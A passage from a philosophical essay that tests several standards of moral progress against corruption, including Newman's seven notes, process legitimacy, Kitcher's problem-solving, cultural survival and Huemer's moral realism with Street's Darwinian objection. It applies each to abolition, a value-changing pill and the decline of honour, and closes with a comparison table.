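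Judging by the earlier agent's values avoids this, because the change can't affect them. By this standard the pill is a corruption, since the servant wanted to leave. Abolition is harder to classify. *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (Huemer 2016) quotes Aristotle's remark that justly acquiring slaves is a kind of hunting or war. By Aristotle's values, freeing all slaves would be a loss. But an American slaveholder who believed that all men are created equal was already violating his own principle. The slaves also belonged to the earlier society, and by their values abolition was plainly a gain. The standard's weakness is that an agent who must always satisfy its earlier values can correct its factual errors, methods and inconsistencies, but can never discover that one of its basic values was wrong.

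One possible test is whether both the earlier and the later agent approve of the change. A man who wants to stop drinking, stops, and is glad he did passes this test, but the servant doesn't. The test also excludes changes that people welcome beforehand and regret afterwards. But it gives every committed slaveholder a veto over abolition. The result also depends on how finely people divide a change into steps. In the story of Gandhi and the pills, Gandhi approves of each small step both before and after taking it, though at the start he would have refused to become the person he ends up being.

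### Newman's seven notes

John Henry Newman needed a more exact test of faithfulness to the past. He was an Anglican priest who was moving towards Rome, and Protestants argued that Catholic teaching had corrupted that of the early Church. According to CBCEW's *Development of Doctrine*, a page by the Catholic bishops of England and Wales, he wrote his essay on the subject in six months and published it unfinished. It included seven tests, which he later more cautiously called "notes". Newman, in *Genuine Developments Contrasted with Corruptions*, explains them partly with examples from outside religion:

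- Preservation of type. A thing keeps its essential character as it grows, as a chick does when it becomes a bird. A magistrate who judges for money has lost his.
- Continuity of principles. People who share a belief may act on opposite principles. The Epicurean and the ascetic both think worldly goods don't last, so one enjoys them and the other gives them up.
- Power of assimilation. A living idea absorbs others without losing its identity, as a state might adopt some of Jeremy Bentham's legal reforms.
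- Logical sequence. The later teaching follows from the earlier one, even if nobody worked out the steps at the time.
- Anticipation of its future. Early hints of a later development count in its favour. Benedictine monks became famous scholars, and the first monastic rule had already required a library in every house.
- Conservative action upon its past. A true development protects what came before it. England's Long Parliament took over the executive in the name of liberty, but liberty depended on keeping the two powers apart.
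- Chronic vigour. A true development stays active for a long time, whereas a corruption soon collapses or turns into something else.

Of Newman's notes, preservation of type, continuity of principles and conservative action work best outside religion. They test what an institution does instead of how it looks. Newman points out that Augustus kept the offices of the Roman republic while holding all the power himself. Diocletian later took a crown, which looked like a great change but altered the constitution very little. A court could use these three notes to judge whether trustees had betrayed a charity.

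The other notes are less reliable. Any long tradition contains early hints of many things, so a historian who knows the outcome can usually find some hint of it. Bad ideas can also absorb other ideas and last a long time. Slavery flourished for thousands of years, and Newman conceded that decay, one form of corruption, can be slow.

Newman thought that Lutheranism had moved step by step into unbelief, and by his test of logical sequence he called this a faithful development of Luther's original idea. His notes therefore test whether an idea has stayed true to the original, and a thoroughly bad idea could pass. Like the standard of earlier values, they can identify moral progress only if the starting point was good.

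They also require someone to decide what the original idea was, which is hard even for a single rule such as the Church's ban on usury. People who used Newman's distinction disagreed widely about Catholic doctrine as a whole. Church Life Journal's *John Henry Newman and the Possibility of Doctrinal Corruption* reports that Newman's brother Francis saw one corruption after another, while the theologians Pusey and Döllinger thought serious corruption began only in the nineteenth century.

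### How the change came about

Another approach judges the process of change, not the values before or after it. In *Premise one*, Ammann (2023) argues that people's values are malleable and asks which changes to them are legitimate. In her example, a man who finds jazz boring comes to love it by listening attentively for weeks, much like Callard's music student. A woman comes to love jazz because a cult uses drugs and coercive persuasion on her. They end up with the same taste, but only the man directed the change and could have slowed or stopped it. Someone who comes to love jazz because a website keeps recommending videos falls in between.

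This standard can settle a case without our deciding whether loving jazz is good. The master clearly fails it, because he deceived his servant and gave her no chance to stop. But if he had explained the pill, let her choose freely and kept an antidote in an unlocked drawer, she could have reversed the change at any time but would never have wanted to. The ability to reverse a change protects people only if they can still question the change afterwards.

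The process standard can also exclude good changes. Ammann accepts that it would forbid pressing a button that made everybody peaceful, but thinks abandoning the standard would risk something much worse. Abolition fits the standard only in part. Public argument helped to end Britain's slave trade, but most slaveholders in the American South gave up their slaves because they lost a war. An advocate could reply that slavery was itself coercion, so the force that ended it removed an obstacle to free reflection. That is a good answer, but it relies on a judgement about slavery as well as about procedure.

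### Judging by results

The philosopher Philip Kitcher measures moral progress by the problems that a change solves. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he described ethics as a social technology, first used to reduce the conflicts that arise when people ignore one another's wishes. On this view, moral progress resembles progress in medicine, where doctors can cure one disease after another without agreeing on what perfect health is. Abolition clearly counts as progress by this measure, because slavery ignored the wishes of millions of people.

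The pill ends the conflict between master and servant, so it succeeds if the problem was her complaints. Kitcher can answer that people should identify problems by discussing them with everyone affected, with good information and mutual sympathy. But the servant would say that her servitude was the problem if asked before taking the pill, and that there was no problem if asked afterward, so the answer depends on when the discussion takes place.

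Buchanan and Powell also doubt that morality's original function can serve as the standard. If morality evolved to help members of a group cooperate, then by that standard a group that cooperates effectively to rob its neighbours is doing well. They treat progress as having several forms, including wider moral concern and the removal of prohibitions on harmless behaviour. This account fits more cases, but it requires further judgements about which forms of concern are justified and which behaviour is harmless.

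Hanson's concern with cultural drift suggests looking instead at whether a culture survives. *Our Big Oops* compares humanity to a driver who must keep a car on the road. Survival is useful to people with very different aims, but staying on the road doesn't determine where the driver should go. Slave societies lasted for millennia, and a society of contented servants might be extremely stable. Hanson himself doesn't treat survival as all that matters. He says that reviving poverty, war and disease might help restore healthy selection, but he considers them severe harms.

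### Does moral truth explain the trend?

If some things are right or wrong whatever anybody thinks, progress means getting closer to the truth about them. Huemer argues that history gives evidence of such progress. People have turned against slavery, torture, conquest and the subjection of women. He argues that this doesn't look like a random walk because the changes fit a coherent outlook based on equal respect for persons, have continued in the same direction for centuries, and have affected nearly every society.

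Huemer proposes that moral progress happens gradually. Some people are slightly less biased than their neighbours and notice a moral error, but they seldom get far beyond the opinions of their time. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Once a society accepts the first reform, later reformers can see the next one. Huemer thinks reformers tend to win because they reason better and hold more influential positions. He compares the resulting convergence to science, where peoples who once had quite different stories about the origin of the Earth now accept the same account.

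These are good reasons to think that some changes had a direction, but the direction may have another cause. Huemer argues that it would take too many coincidences for abolition, votes for women and the decline of torture each to have a separate cause, such as industry in the case of abolition. However, a single cause, such as wider education or the appeal of arguments about harm and fairness, could have influenced all three. He also cannot easily think of any issue on which attitudes have become less liberal, though immigrants' rights are one exception in the data of Strimling's team. Jackson and Medvedev did not find steady convergence between countries either.

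Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, challenges the idea that people could have found such truths at all. People nearly everywhere think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Creatures with the opposite values would have left fewer descendants. Someone who believes in independent moral truths has to explain how this evolutionary pressure is related to them, and Street thinks that both possible answers fail:

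- There is no relation. Evolution then pushed human values about as wind and tides push a boat that is meant to reach Bermuda. It might arrive, but only by luck, so most moral judgements are probably false.
- Evolution favoured ancestors who could recognize moral truths. Street thinks there is a simpler explanation. Parents who feel they ought to protect their children have more surviving children, whether or not the feeling is true. Like the reflex that pulls a hand from a hot surface, it links a situation to a useful response.

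Street argues that people can only test some of their values against others, so they can't rely on reflection to correct their values if evolution distorted nearly all of them. The values they used as the test would probably be distorted too.

Huemer answers that liberal values often oppose the biases evolution would produce, such as favouring one's own group or admiring conquest, so evolution discredits the older values more than the newer ones. He thinks people discover moral truths by reason, as they do mathematical truths, and points out that numbers, like moral truths, don't cause beliefs. But liberal values such as equal respect could also come from evolved feelings, like sympathy and gratitude, which people then applied more consistently. If so, the conflict between equal respect and other evolved feelings would not show that reason had found an independent truth.

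Other philosophers attack different parts of the dilemma. Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to a link between evolution and moral truth are flawed. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out a common reply, that the same reasoning would undermine independent facts about what people have reason to believe, a conclusion much harder to accept. *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's realism doesn't need a link between evolution and moral truth, so it escapes Street's version of the dilemma but faces another.

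Even if moral realists are right, moral truth is hard to use as a test of progress. A slaveholder and an abolitionist can both claim to have found the moral truth, and each will check their own claim using moral judgement that the other distrusts.

### Where the standards part

| Standard | Abolition of slavery | The pill | Decline of honour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's values | Progress | Corruption, except to the servant | Mostly progress |
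| The earlier agent's values | Progress for slaves, corruption for committed slaveholders | Corruption | Corruption for duellists |
| Approval before and after | Fails if slaveholders have a veto | Fails | Fails if duellists have a veto |
| Newman's notes | Depends on the society's original principles | Corruption | Depends on what honour was for |
| Quality of the process | Good where argument won, doubtful where armies did | Corruption | Mixed |
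| Solving problems | Progress | Progress if only complaints count | Progress where courts keep order |
| Survival of the culture | Unclear | Unclear | Possibly harmful |
| Moral truth, if Huemer is right | Progress | Corruption | Progress |

The pill looks most like progress under the two standards that consider only results, because what the servant wanted before she took it doesn't count. Abolition looks least like progress under standards that let slaveholders block it. Much of the disagreement about abolition disappears if the slaves' earlier wishes count as much as their masters'.

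The standards also disagree about the decline of honour, but for other reasons. Where there are no effective courts, a man's reputation for revenge may be all that protects his family and cattle, so the decline could solve a problem in one place and create one in another. Hanson lists less war and less dominance among the habits modern people have adopted that may make their culture less likely to survive. But Huemer notes that Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. He thinks changing attitudes to killing were one cause among many.

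The sociologist Peter Berger argued in 1970 that modern societies had replaced honour, which depended on a person's rank and role, with dignity, which everyone has. If honour mattered because nobody should have to live with contempt, equal dignity extends that concern to the servants and women whom honour mostly left out. Judged by Newman's notes, the change would then look more like development than corruption. A duellist could object that he risked his life for respect that had to be earned, and equal dignity does not provide that.

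The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues in *The Honor Code* (2010) that appeals to honour helped to end duelling, the binding of girls' feet in China and Britain's part in the slave trade, because people became ashamed of what their class or nation did. If he is right, a society that stops caring about its honour loses one of its motives for reform.
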